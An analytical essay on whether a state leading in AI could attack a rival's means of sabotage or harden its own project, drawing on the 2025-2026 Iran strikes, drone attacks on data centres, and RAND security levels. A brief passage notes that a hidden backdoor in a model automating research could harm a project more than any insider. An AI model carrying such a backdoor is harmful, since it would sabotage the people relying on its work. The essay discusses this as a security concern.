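Arden can arrest only the Corvian agents it knows about. An engineer who has secretly worked for Corvia since joining an AI company may not have done anything yet that would give her away. As with an unused software flaw, Arden may discover her only when Corvia uses her.

Corvia may not need trained agents. Delaney suggests that China could covertly hire American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, damage a data centre's grid connection, or even blow up the data centre. Several European governments have accused Russia of recruiting amateurs online for arson and similar jobs. Arresting such people does their sponsor little harm, because it can hire more from abroad, even during the dash.

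Arden can't confiscate the tools either, because common ones like diggers and rifles can cut cables and wreck transformers. In 2013 gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a substation in California. Repairs took nearly a month, although the utility avoided a blackout by rerouting power. Arden's best protection against attacks like this is guards, spare transformers and backup power, which make the project harder to sabotage but don't disarm anyone.

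Some of a rival's weapons may already be inside the leading state. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with drones it had smuggled deep into Russia. James Fearon mentions the raid in his chapter for Perry World House, which argues that smuggling is very hard to stop. If Corvia had hidden drones in a rented warehouse near Arden's largest data centre, they would survive any attack on Corvia. Arden's police could reduce all these threats, but they could never be sure they had removed them.

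### Missiles that can reach the leader

Missiles could do damage in an hour that saboteurs might not manage in a month, but the distance between the United States and China limits the use of conventional missiles. Delaney notes that China does not seem able to fire its long-range missiles, the DF-41 and DF-5B, in a way that would let the Americans know the strike was non-nuclear. He thinks this might make China especially reluctant to use missiles against data centres.

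American assessments mostly support his view. The Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese military power treat both missiles as nuclear weapons. But the 2023 report said that China might be exploring conventional missiles of intercontinental range, and the Pentagon estimates that a newer missile, the DF-27, has a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres, enough to reach Alaska and Hawaii. Chinese submarines could also bring cruise missiles closer. So China probably has few conventional weapons that could hit data centres in the continental United States, but that may change.

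If Corvia is in China's position, Arden has little reason to attack its conventional missiles, because few of them threaten the project. The missiles that threaten it are mostly nuclear. Attacking those would amount to a disarming strike on Corvia's nuclear forces, even if Arden used only conventional weapons and wanted only to protect its data centres.

If China were ahead in AI, its rival could strike much farther with conventional weapons. American B-2 bombers flew from Missouri to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. To protect its AI project from such a raid, China would have to disable bombers at bases in the middle of the United States, including B-2s, which also carry nuclear bombs.

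Of the nuclear attacks that would not destroy a city, an explosion high above the atmosphere would do the most damage to AI. Its radiation knocks electrons loose from the air below, and as these spiral in the Earth's magnetic field they give off an electromagnetic pulse that can burn out electronics over a huge area. The size of the effect is disputed. In a 2019 study, the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, predicted regional blackouts but considered a nationwide grid failure unlikely. A data centre's own equipment might be damaged even where the grid recovered.

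Corvia might need only one warhead, exploding somewhere above the middle of Arden, so the missile would not have to be accurate. To remove this option, Arden would have to destroy or intercept practically every long-range missile Corvia has, including those at sea.

### Why a limited attack could look like a nuclear one

Nuclear-armed states have some overlap between their conventional and nuclear forces, known as entanglement. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, was most concerned about the satellites, radars and communication links that serve both kinds of force, because non-nuclear weapons can increasingly reach them.

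Acton described three ways a conventional attack on these systems could lead to nuclear war. The victim might fear that it was about to lose the ability to retaliate, and fire while it still could. It might mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike, which Acton called misinterpreted warning. Or it might feel pressure to act before it lost the sensors it would need to limit the damage in a nuclear war, such as those that guide its missile defences. He called this the damage-limitation window.

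Suppose Arden sets out to destroy only Corvia's conventional missiles. Some of Corvia's missiles may be able to carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, as China's DF-26 can, and Arden's pilots could not tell which from the air. Arden would probably also jam radars and cut the links between commanders and launchers, and Corvia's nuclear commanders may depend on the same radars and links. For the first hours, an attack meant to protect a few data centres would look to Corvia much like an attempt to destroy its nuclear arsenal.

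A cyberattack on Corvia's command systems might look even worse. Fearon points out that it would disable them only temporarily, so an attacker that wanted to remove a nuclear threat for good would have to follow up with strikes or overthrow the government. Corvia's generals know this too, so if their systems failed, they would have reason to expect missiles next.

Arden could announce that its aims were limited and leave Corvia's early-warning radars alone. That might help, but a state about to launch a nuclear first strike would have good reason to make the same announcement. In the earlier dash model, Arden could accept only about a 3 per cent chance of nuclear war, and entanglement makes it hard to be confident that the chance is that low.

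### Israel, the United States and Iran

The campaign against Iran is the nearest recent precedent for disarming a state's physical means of striking back. It fits the objection only in part, because Iran had no nuclear weapons, and because Israel and the United States were trying to stop a breakout, while Arden wants to make one. But the campaign shows how much of a missile force a first attack can destroy and how quickly the victim can rebuild it.

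For years, Iran's most important deterrent against Israel was the rocket arsenal of Hezbollah, the armed group it backs in Lebanon. Hezbollah opened fire on Israel in October 2023. The Israeli campaign that followed prepared the way for an attack on Iran, though Israel did not fight it simply for that reason. In September 2024 Israel set off explosives hidden in Hezbollah's pagers and radios, killed its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and bombed its rocket stores. By the ceasefire that November, the group had suffered major losses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026). It stayed out of the war when Israel attacked Iran seven months later.

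Israel began that attack on 13 June 2025. It struck nuclear sites, missile launchers, air defences and senior commanders at about the same time, and the United States bombed the main nuclear sites on 22 June. Fox News' *Iran says it can strike the US and Israel for two years* reported open-source estimates that Iran ended the twelve-day war with at most half of its missiles and 60 to 75 per cent fewer launchers. Iran itself had fired some of the missing missiles. Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran analyst, told Fox that the attacks on launchers forced Iran to choose between "using or losing" its missiles, the pressure Schelling had described.

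Iran rebuilt faster than some experts expected. Danny Citrinowicz, an Israeli analyst, told Fox that replacing the launchers would be extremely difficult because Israel had hit every site where Iran made missiles. Eight months later, Iran had about 470 launchers by Israeli estimates, more than twice as many as had survived the strikes. Simone Ledeen, a former Pentagon official, said that Iran fully rebuilt its missile arsenal in that time.

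Her claim is hard to reconcile with the published production figures. The highest estimate that the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported, from Secretary of State Marco Rubio, was just over 100 missiles a month. At that rate, Iran would have added about 800 by the end of February, for a total of 1,800 to 2,300. Pre-war estimates were 2,500 to 2,900, so either Iran built missiles faster than anyone has reported, or more survived than outsiders thought.

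When Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, they mainly targeted its ability to strike back. The opening strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and many commanders. American forces then concentrated on missile and drone sites, air defences, the navy, weapons factories and command centres. A list of 13 target categories that the American command published in April did not include nuclear facilities, although Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* says that some were hit.

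Estimates of the damage varied widely. During the fighting, *Iran's Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out*, published by JINSA, an American institute that promotes military cooperation with Israel, put Iran's launcher losses at roughly 75 per cent. In May, news outlets drawing on intelligence assessments reported that Iran had kept as much as 75 per cent of its mobile launchers. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, told senators that such published figures were not accurate, Medill reported.

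This is partly because American and Israeli aircraft had often trapped launchers in underground bases by collapsing the entrances. According to Business Standard's *Iran's missile, drone arsenal rebound despite US, Israeli strikes*, which drew on a New York Times report, Iran dug out around 100 launchers within days of the April ceasefire. An analyst might have counted the same launcher as lost in March and as surviving in April. For a leading state planning to race ahead, burying a launcher is a poor substitute for destroying it, because it disables the launcher for weeks at most unless the bombing continues.

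By November 2026, American intelligence estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*. Rosenberg (2026), in *Iran producing 50 ballistic missiles monthly, has stockpile of 1,700 missiles*, reports a Western assessment that production was about half the pre-war rate.

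| Date | Ballistic missiles | Launchers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the June 2025 war | About 3,000 | 500 to 600 | Fox News |
| After the June 2025 war | 1,000 to 1,500 | 150 to 200 | Fox News |
| February 2026 | 2,500 to 2,900 | About 470 | Rosenberg, Business Standard |
| April 2026 | About 2,000, once dug out | About 280 | Business Standard |
| November 2026 | 1,500 to 2,500 | Unclear | Hindustan Times |

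These numbers don't add up either. If Iran started the 2026 war with 2,500 missiles, fired at least 2,200 and made 50 a month, it would have had only about 700 in November, even if the strikes had destroyed none. The officials who produced the November estimate gave it low confidence. Arden could face the same problem with Corvia, and if it couldn't count Corvia's missiles to within a thousand, it couldn't know whether it had destroyed enough of them.

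Iran's surviving forces did serious damage. The Congressional Research Service reports that Iranian attacks damaged or destroyed hundreds of buildings at American bases and effectively halted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz early in the war. The price of Brent crude rose from about $72 a barrel the day before the first strikes to $118 at the end of March. Much of the damage came from cheap weapons such as drones and mines, and one analysis the Service cites concluded that Iran could replace its drones faster than its missiles.

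Disarming Iran also depleted the attackers' weapons stocks. According to one estimate from April, the United States used about a third of its Tomahawk cruise missiles and more than half of its main missile-defence interceptors. If Arden used up its interceptors in the same way, it would have fewer left to protect its data centres from further strikes by Corvia.

The war had not ended by early December. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that attacks on tankers were continuing, that the United States was still blockading Iran's ports, and that President Trump had said new Israeli strikes would "make sense". Hezbollah had resumed its attacks in March, fifteen months after its ceasefire. In September Iran's state news agency described a new doctrine of striking first at signs of an imminent attack. Iran's security chief also threatened to attack American-owned data centres in the Middle East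 if the United States struck again, according to the news roundup *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP*.

The strikes had badly damaged Iran's nuclear programme, but outsiders could no longer check what was left. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, claimed they had destroyed over 80 per cent of the country's nuclear industry. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Its inspectors had visited Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025. Iran had also kept them out of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

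Perry World House (2026) concluded that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make it give up its nuclear programme through negotiation "have not thus far succeeded". However, there is no public evidence that Iran has built a bomb, so the strikes may have delayed its programme.

Arden only has to get through its dash, so disabling Corvia's capacity temporarily might be enough. Iran seems to have needed most of a year to recover after June 2025, which is longer than a six-month dash. In the dash model, Arden had to disable at least 37 per cent of Corvia's capacity for such a dash to be worth trying, and Iran lost a larger share of its launchers than that.

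But the model assumes that sabotage weakens in proportion to the forces destroyed, which is a bad assumption for missiles. If the dash depends on a few large sites, Corvia needs only a few missiles to get through. Iran still had at least 150 launchers after the most successful round of strikes, even though its opponents had far stronger air forces. Almost everything its missiles could hit was in the Middle East, so they never threatened the American homeland. Israel and the United States also did not have to fear a nuclear reply when they killed Iran's leader. Arden would have a harder task against Corvia, which could destroy its cities.

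### Could AI neutralise a nuclear arsenal?

Arden's position would change completely if AI could disable Corvia's nuclear weapons. Some fear that AI could find hidden submarines and launchers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes furthest, claiming that superintelligent systems could find an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

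Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think he could be right but are unsure. Nuclear weapons are old technology, and the first ones contained no computers. The weapons aren't connected to networks, so nobody can hack them directly, though an attacker might get into the systems that transmit launch orders. Submarines are hard to find partly because churning seawater limits how much usable information about engine noise can reach a listening machine, however capable the machine is.

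Fearon is more confident that the attack would fail. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons all at once. This would take thousands of steps, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If an attack had 1,000 independent steps that all had to go right, and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of success, it would succeed only about 37 per cent of the time. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real plans can tolerate some failures and real failures are not independent. Fearon argues that even a superintelligent planner could not reliably estimate its chances of success.

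Fearon also draws on Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that no computer could solve the attacker's problem. To track every weapon, the attacker would have to combine signals from huge numbers of sensors into one accurate picture, and the defender could make this arbitrarily harder by adding decoys. The one exception Fearon allows is that an AI might disarm a country by brainwashing its leaders, but he thinks nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems in that case.

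A nuclear state that felt threatened would also adapt. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop, apparently partly because it worries about American defences. Fearon relays a suggestion that if submarines became easy to find at sea, China could keep its missile submarines in Lake Qinghai and the United States could keep its own in Lake Superior. A state could also hide nuclear weapons inside its rival's territory in advance. Goldstein and Salib expect that some governments might give launch authority to more people, or build systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. These measures would make a disarming attack less likely to work but an accidental launch more likely.

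Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, also doubted that AI would soon end mutual nuclear vulnerability. Most of this debate is about AI more powerful than the leader would have when it launched a disarming attack, since it would attack before racing ahead. If superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power, today's AI, or next year's, would struggle more. Militaries also take years, not months, to absorb AI, according to Perry World House's 2026 paper.

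Fearon takes seriously the short-term danger that a state well ahead of its rival might be able to find all of the rival's cyber intrusions and disable the rival's military command systems at the same time. This could give it a large advantage in a conventional war. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. If it were, Arden could use the same advantage against Corvia's hackers and conventional forces, even with Corvia's nuclear weapons intact.

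However, Corvia's leaders may not share Fearon's confidence in their arsenal. The introduction to the Perry World House collection summarises a warning by Karl Mueller, another contributor, that stability depends on what decision-makers believe AI can do. A belief that Arden was about to neutralise Corvia's weapons could lead to an attack even if it were false.

### Would a nuclear threat over an AI project be credible?

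If Corvia keeps its nuclear weapons, it could threaten to use them unless Arden abandons its project. Arden would then have to decide whether to believe the threat. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear threats work only when the stakes are high enough for the country making them. The American arsenal didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion didn't threaten the survival of the United States, so the Americans could not credibly claim they would risk their own cities over it.

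Training an AI model seems even less worth a nuclear war, because it kills nobody, takes no territory and proceeds in small steps. China has also long promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and Delaney notes that it has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. He thinks a state could make its threats more believable by starting with small acts of sabotage and escalating from there.

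Fearon gives a reason to take the slower state more seriously. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares most can win the auction even if it is much weaker. North Korea's economy is tiny, but its leader probably cares more about staying in power than any other government cares about removing him. If Corvia believed it was fighting for its survival and Arden only for an advantage, Corvia could outbid Arden. If Arden believed that it would be dominated if it stopped, both sides could end up accepting a very high risk of nuclear war.

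Whether Corvia sees the race as a fight for survival depends partly on whether it expects its nuclear weapons to keep deterring attacks. Goldstein and Salib argue that if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the winner of the race will not rule the world. In that case, a defeated Corvia would lose influence abroad but keep its independence, and Arden could reasonably doubt that it would start a nuclear war over a data centre. If Corvia's leaders instead expect AI to make their arsenal useless, they have a much stronger reason to threaten nuclear war while they still can, and the threat is more believable.

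This gives Arden a reason not to attack Corvia's missiles, even if it plans to dash. As long as those missiles are safe, Corvia can lose the race and still defend itself, so Arden has some grounds for thinking that Corvia will not go to nuclear war over AI. Once Arden bombs a missile base, Corvia has to assume that its nuclear weapons are next, and its threat of nuclear war becomes much easier to believe.

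## Putting the AI project beyond the rival's reach

Attacking Corvia's missiles could start the war Arden wants to avoid. Arden could instead protect its own project. If the earlier model is roughly right, good protection would lengthen the dash Arden is willing to risk by about as much as disarming Corvia would. Arden could bury its data centres, spread its work over many sites, shoot down incoming drones and missiles, secure its laboratories, vet its staff, or hide what it is doing. Each method stops some kinds of sabotage but does little against others, and the strongest take years to put in place.

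### Data centres as targets

Until 2026, the debate about missile strikes on data centres was mostly theoretical. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it (AP, *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters*, 2026). These were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). An Iranian news agency said the aim in Bahrain was to find out how such centres supported the enemy's military, so Iran was not trying to slow anybody's AI research.

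Amazon designed its network to survive the loss of a site by splitting each region into at least three zones, far enough apart that one accident shouldn't disable two of them. Iranian drones knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Redundancy designed for fires and floods gives much less protection against an enemy who can target several sites at once.

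Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) found the sites still mostly offline six months later, as long as the whole dash in the earlier example. Amazon said in September that it could not restore data stored only at two of them, according to Mint's *Decoded*. But Amazon may have had little reason to rebuild while the strikes continued, and a government in the middle of a dash would repair its sites with more urgency. Pattanaik (2026), in *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, describes a further strike around the start of April. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports, without confirming it, Iran's claim in July to have destroyed the site with cruise missiles.

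Russia and Ukraine then began hitting each other's data centres. Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a Scientific American article relayed by a Ukrainian news agency, reports that a Russian attack destroyed one in Kyiv on 23 September. Only about one in twenty of its owner's customers were affected, because the company had reserved spare capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that in October Ukrainian drones "took out" three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. The one at Sasovo caught fire and suspended operations. It housed two of Yandex's AI supercomputers, according to a Reuters report cited in Police1's *Protecting America’s data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*. Mint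 adds that export restrictions make it hard for Russia to replace the American chips in such machines.

Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that most people saw missile attacks on data centres as "beyond the pale". That is no longer so clear. Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, calls the attacks on data centres a new front in war, and one of the countries attacked, Russia, has nuclear weapons. But all of these attacks took place in wars already under way, and bombing a rival's data centres in peacetime would still be a far bigger step.

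### Burying the data centres

The obvious way to protect AI data centres from drones and missiles is to build them underground. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building on the surface and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

The cost estimate looks reasonable for a very large project. Hindustan Times puts the price of an AI data centre at no less than $50 billion per gigawatt of power, and the largest sites now draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. If chips and other computing equipment make up two thirds of that price and burial triples only the remaining third, a gigawatt would cost about $83 billion underground. Five gigawatts, the size planned for a campus in Abu Dhabi, would cost over $400 billion, compared with $250 billion on the surface. A government that expected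 to gain permanent dominance might still pay that.

Time is the harder constraint. If a surface site takes two years to build, a buried one would take six to ten. Engineers have put machinery on this scale inside mountains before, but the Dinorwig hydroelectric station in Wales, which can generate about 1.7 gigawatts, took ten years to build.

A data centre is also harder to bury than a power station, because a gigawatt of chips gives off nearly a gigawatt of heat, which has to be carried to the surface. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment as saying of existing data centres, "If you knock out some of the chillers you can take them fully offline." Tunnels would protect Arden's chips, but Corvia could still attack the cooling towers, power lines and cables. These attacks would do less lasting damage, because Arden can replace a cooling tower more easily than a hall full of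 chips.

Current plans are much smaller. *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных*, from the Russian technology site ServerNews, reports that two American companies, Traysar and Armada, want to put modular AI data centres underground for the military. Armada's largest module draws 10 megawatts, so matching a one-gigawatt site would take a hundred. Officials in the Emirates have suggested underground sites and drone defences since the Iranian strikes. Russia's state telecoms company, Rostelecom, has raised the idea of underground data centres in talks with a mining company, according to Slashdot's *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Spur Hasty Russian Plans For Underground Data Centers* (2026). These are early proposals, and none shows that anyone can run a frontier AI project underground.

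Building underground doesn't keep out hackers, either. Iran had put its centrifuges at Natanz underground and kept their control systems off the internet, but Stuxnet still reached them.

The benefit of burying data centres depends on which state is ahead. China has few conventional weapons that could hit data centres in the continental United States, so the United States would gain little from burying its own unless it feared nuclear attack or smuggled drones. China would gain more if it led, but it would have to dig deeper because the United States has bombs built for buried targets, and dropped twelve of its heaviest on Iran's mountain enrichment plant at Fordow in June 2025.

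### Spreading the work

Arden could instead use so many sites that Corvia can't hit enough of them, but training a model this way is difficult. When thousands of chips train one model, each works out a small correction from its share of the data, and the chips combine their corrections before taking the next step. They do this a huge number of times, so slow connections between them delay the whole run.

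Researchers have found ways to reduce the traffic. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets each group of chips train alone for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. In tests on small models, it performed as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model with ten billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, on computers on three continents. Leading models are far larger, and their developers have mostly relied on a few big sites with fast private connections. OpenAI said it trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and in 2025 Microsoft linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to work on the same jobs.

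A dash might be easier to spread across several sites than a single training run. Much of automated research would consist of separate experiments and AI agents writing code, which can run in different places. Under Gan's assumption that research needs four times as much compute to go twice as fast, losing one of two equal sites would slow Arden by about 29 per cent. If Arden had twenty equal sites, Corvia would have to destroy fifteen to halve its speed.

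The Kyiv company's spare capacity abroad shows how well dispersal can work, but websites can run on almost any server. Arden would need spare AI chips, and keeping them idle would slow its dash. If Arden used those chips, it would lose whatever share of its research Corvia destroyed.

Dispersal helps against missiles but can make sabotage by insiders and hackers easier. Twenty sites need twenty sets of guards, and far more people have access to them. The cables between sites become targets, and one flaw in the software that all the sites run could let Corvia's hackers into every one.

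### Air defence

Data centres already have guards, fences and cameras, but AP points out that these are meant to keep out intruders. After the Iranian strikes, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council, suggested that data centres in the Gulf might need missile defence.

Stokel-Walker cites cheaper measures recommended by an analyst at the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres: protective screens around generators and ventilation units, and nets to obstruct aerial reconnaissance. Operators can also use radar, cameras and radio sensors to spot approaching drones. Stopping them is harder, because aviation law generally forbids companies to jam drones or shoot them down without official permission, and some newer drones send no control signal to detect. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the United States also lacks a doctrine for defending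 data centres, which would define the responsibilities of the military, civilian agencies and companies.

Even good air defences let some drones through. If Corvia sends twenty drones and Arden's defences stop each one with 90 per cent probability, at least one gets through 88 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent the figure falls to 18 per cent. One small drone may break only a few cooling units, so Arden can tolerate some getting through. But Russia had spent years defending itself against Ukrainian drones and still lost three data centres in a few days. Air defences would also do little against a nuclear explosion high above the country unless they could reach the missile that carried it.

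### Laboratory security and staff

Arden is most likely to face sabotage by hackers and insiders, because using them is much less risky than firing a missile. The usual standard for protection against them is a 2024 RAND report on securing model weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to copy a model. The report defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should usually stop.

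| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's highest security level, level five, is meant to withstand an operation with about a thousand skilled people, several years and up to a billion dollars. If Corvia thought its survival was at stake, it would spend at least that much, so Arden would need level five. RAND's measures at this level include completely isolating the network that holds the weights from the outside world. RAND expected this to take years and to need the government's help.

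AI companies were far from meeting level five in 2025. Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted to. No company has since publicly shown that it meets that level.

RAND's levels also measure protection against theft, not sabotage. A saboteur doesn't have to get the weights out and may only need to get something harmful in, such as a corrupted software update. Isolation makes both theft and sabotage harder, but a laboratory could guard its weights perfectly and still lose electricity because Corvia had hacked the power company. Isolation also slows research, since staff can't easily use outside software or work from home.

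Vetting staff has similar drawbacks. An American top-secret clearance often takes more than six months, and requiring one would exclude or deter many good researchers. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 about as many of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China as in the United States. Vetting can also fail. The Manhattan Project kept its scientists at a guarded site in the desert and censored their letters, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

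A reader commenting on Delaney's essay suggests that once AI agents do all the work, laboratories could do without most of the human employees a rival might recruit. Arden would then have to worry about the agents instead, because a hidden backdoor in a model that does all the research could do more harm than any single employee.

### Secrecy

The cheapest protection might be to keep Corvia from learning what to attack, or when. Each extra month Corvia takes to notice the dash leaves it one month less for sabotage.

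Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that states would struggle to see a rival's progress even if nobody tried to hide it, for four reasons. First, governments watch compute, chips and data centres because they can count them, but progress also depends on better algorithms, architectures and use of data. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost far less to develop than its American competitors. Second, a breakthrough might come faster than spies can report it. Third, many laboratories at many sites are working on AI at once. Fourth, watching requires espionage, which can provoke a crisis, especially if the watchers also steal what they find.

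Arnold concludes that MAIM could fail if a state misses a real dash or mistakes ordinary activity for one, such as when a rival stockpiles chips for a new cloud service. He also describes a spiral in which each side might reason that a rival that thinks superintelligence is near will attack, and that it must therefore attack first. This comes close to the disarming attack, though he doesn't say whether the targets would be AI projects or the forces that threaten them. The same fear could justify either.

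Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, not just one under MAIM. That seems right, though it doesn't help Corvia. If Corvia's deterrent works only when it sees the dash in time, anything that hides the dash weakens the deterrent.

Physical secrecy is hard because data centres are huge, and a one-gigawatt site needs power lines and cooling that satellites can see. Camouflage might still help against drones, which is presumably why Russia is considering it (Cawley, 2026, *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed*). The reader who commented on automation below Delaney's essay also expects falling costs to make secrecy easier. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, a training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about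 $4 million in five years, and a state could easily hide that. But these savings mostly help followers. Arden wants capabilities that nobody has reached yet, which are expensive when new.

Secrecy is also easier for some leading states than for others. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, because China's government faces fewer limits on watching its own citizens. So China might be able to hide an attempt to race ahead when the United States could not.

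### The construction window

Hardening protects a project only once it is in place, and a rival can often detect it before then. The construction window is the time between detection and completion. For a tunnel complex that takes six to ten years to build, the window could be many times longer than the dash the complex is meant to protect.

Corvia's chance of stopping a dash falls as the tunnels near completion, so it has a reason to act early. Suppose Corvia would lose 100 units if Arden dominated it, and 20 from retaliation if it wrecked the unfinished site. It would have an 80 per cent chance of stopping a later dash if it had wrecked the site, but only 10 per cent if the tunnels were finished. Leaving aside any losses from that later sabotage, Corvia should attack if it thinks the chance of a dash is above about 29 per cent. If Arden would just dig again elsewhere, so that the attack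 preserved only half of this 70-point advantage, the threshold would rise to about 57 per cent.

States have attacked unfinished projects before. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 before it had started up, and a Syrian one in 2007 while it was still under construction. Ukraine hit a data centre that Russia's largest bank was still building, according to Mint. But states don't always attack a project they discover before it is finished. American, British and French leaders revealed Iran's plant at Fordow in 2009, about two years before it began enriching uranium, and nobody bombed it until 2025.

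Corvia could also use the window to bargain. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggests that a state could threaten to sabotage any rival that tried to build a large underground data centre. This threat would be more believable than one against a finished site, because Corvia could carry it out with less force. It might also stop the digging before Arden had spent much.

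Improvements to digital security are much harder for a rival to see. Arden could isolate its research network in months, and Corvia might learn about it only when its hackers lost access. An impatient leader would probably do this first and build underground later, if at all. In the meantime, Corvia could no longer covertly hack the project but could still attack it physically, which is more dangerous.

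### When a shield looks like a threat

Protecting your own buildings could alarm a rival even though it doesn't sound aggressive. Missile defence didn't sound aggressive at first either. In 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that both countries should limit their missile defences. McNamara argued that if one side could stop the other's missiles, the other would build more of them, and in a crisis it might fear that the defended side was about to strike. Kosygin was indignant, since he thought defence was moral and attack was not.

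The Soviet government later changed its mind, and in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 both countries gave up nationwide missile defences. Each could defend two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and in 1974 they cut this to one site. The treaty also forbade each side to hide its missile defences from the other's satellites. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

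Hardening an AI project threatens sabotage deterrence because it makes racing ahead safer, much as a missile shield makes it safer to launch a nuclear attack. Corvia can't tell from Arden's tunnels whether Arden plans to race ahead or is just afraid of drones. If Corvia assumes the worst, it may sabotage the project before the tunnels are finished.

The comparison is weaker for laboratory security. An interceptor does little except stop missiles, but a secure laboratory also stops criminals and terrorists from stealing a dangerous model, and might help contain a model that its developers had lost control of. Corvia benefits from both. But the same security also keeps out Corvia's own spies. Wildeford and Delaney point out that stealing models could let China stay competitive even if its own AI industry fell behind. If Arden stops Corvia's thefts, the gap between the two countries may widen,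 and Corvia will have more reason to sabotage Arden.

Limits on laboratory security would also be harder for inspectors to verify, because satellites can count interceptors and radars but can't see whether a company has disconnected a network.

### Should the leader harden its project?

| Source | View of hardening | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Khoja | States should avoid hardening that looks like a drastic escalation | It invites panic, and with a refusal to negotiate it shows hostile intent |
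| Wildeford and Delaney | Hardening, concealment and threats of retaliation are a real alternative to MAIM | They keep open the chance of a decisive American victory |
| Delaney | It depends on whether one prefers MAIM or an American race | Weak cyber defences may keep a conflict below missile strikes |
| Arnold, in AI Frontiers | He concentrates on visibility, which he thinks is already poor | Secrecy and fast progress make mistakes likely |

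Hendrycks and Khoja treat hardening as a provocation only when the state also refuses talks and inspection. The 2026 attacks make even this harder to interpret, because any country near a war now has an ordinary reason to bury or camouflage its data centres. Russia, for example, wants to hide its data centres even though it is not close to leading in AI. A rival would learn more from whether a state still allowed inspections than from how deeply it had buried its data centres.

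Wildeford and Delaney's alternative depends heavily on the threat of massive retaliation, which has no construction window because a government can announce it in an afternoon. The commenter who defends MAIM calls such threats "effective hardening" and finds the strategy plausible but destabilising. The threat would probably work best against missiles, because everyone would know who had fired them, and much less well against a severed cable or a corrupted training run, where Arden might never find out who was responsible. Laboratory security covers different dangers from retaliation, so a leader that wanted to escape sabotage deterrence without digging would need both.

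Delaney argues that someone who wants the United States to race should favour early hardening, distributed training and measures to convince China that America doesn't intend to crush it. Someone who prefers MAIM, he says, should put data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and should not pursue "cybersecurity level 5", presumably RAND's top level. Without that level of security, China could see more of what American laboratories were doing and interfere with them by hacking, so it would have less need for missiles.

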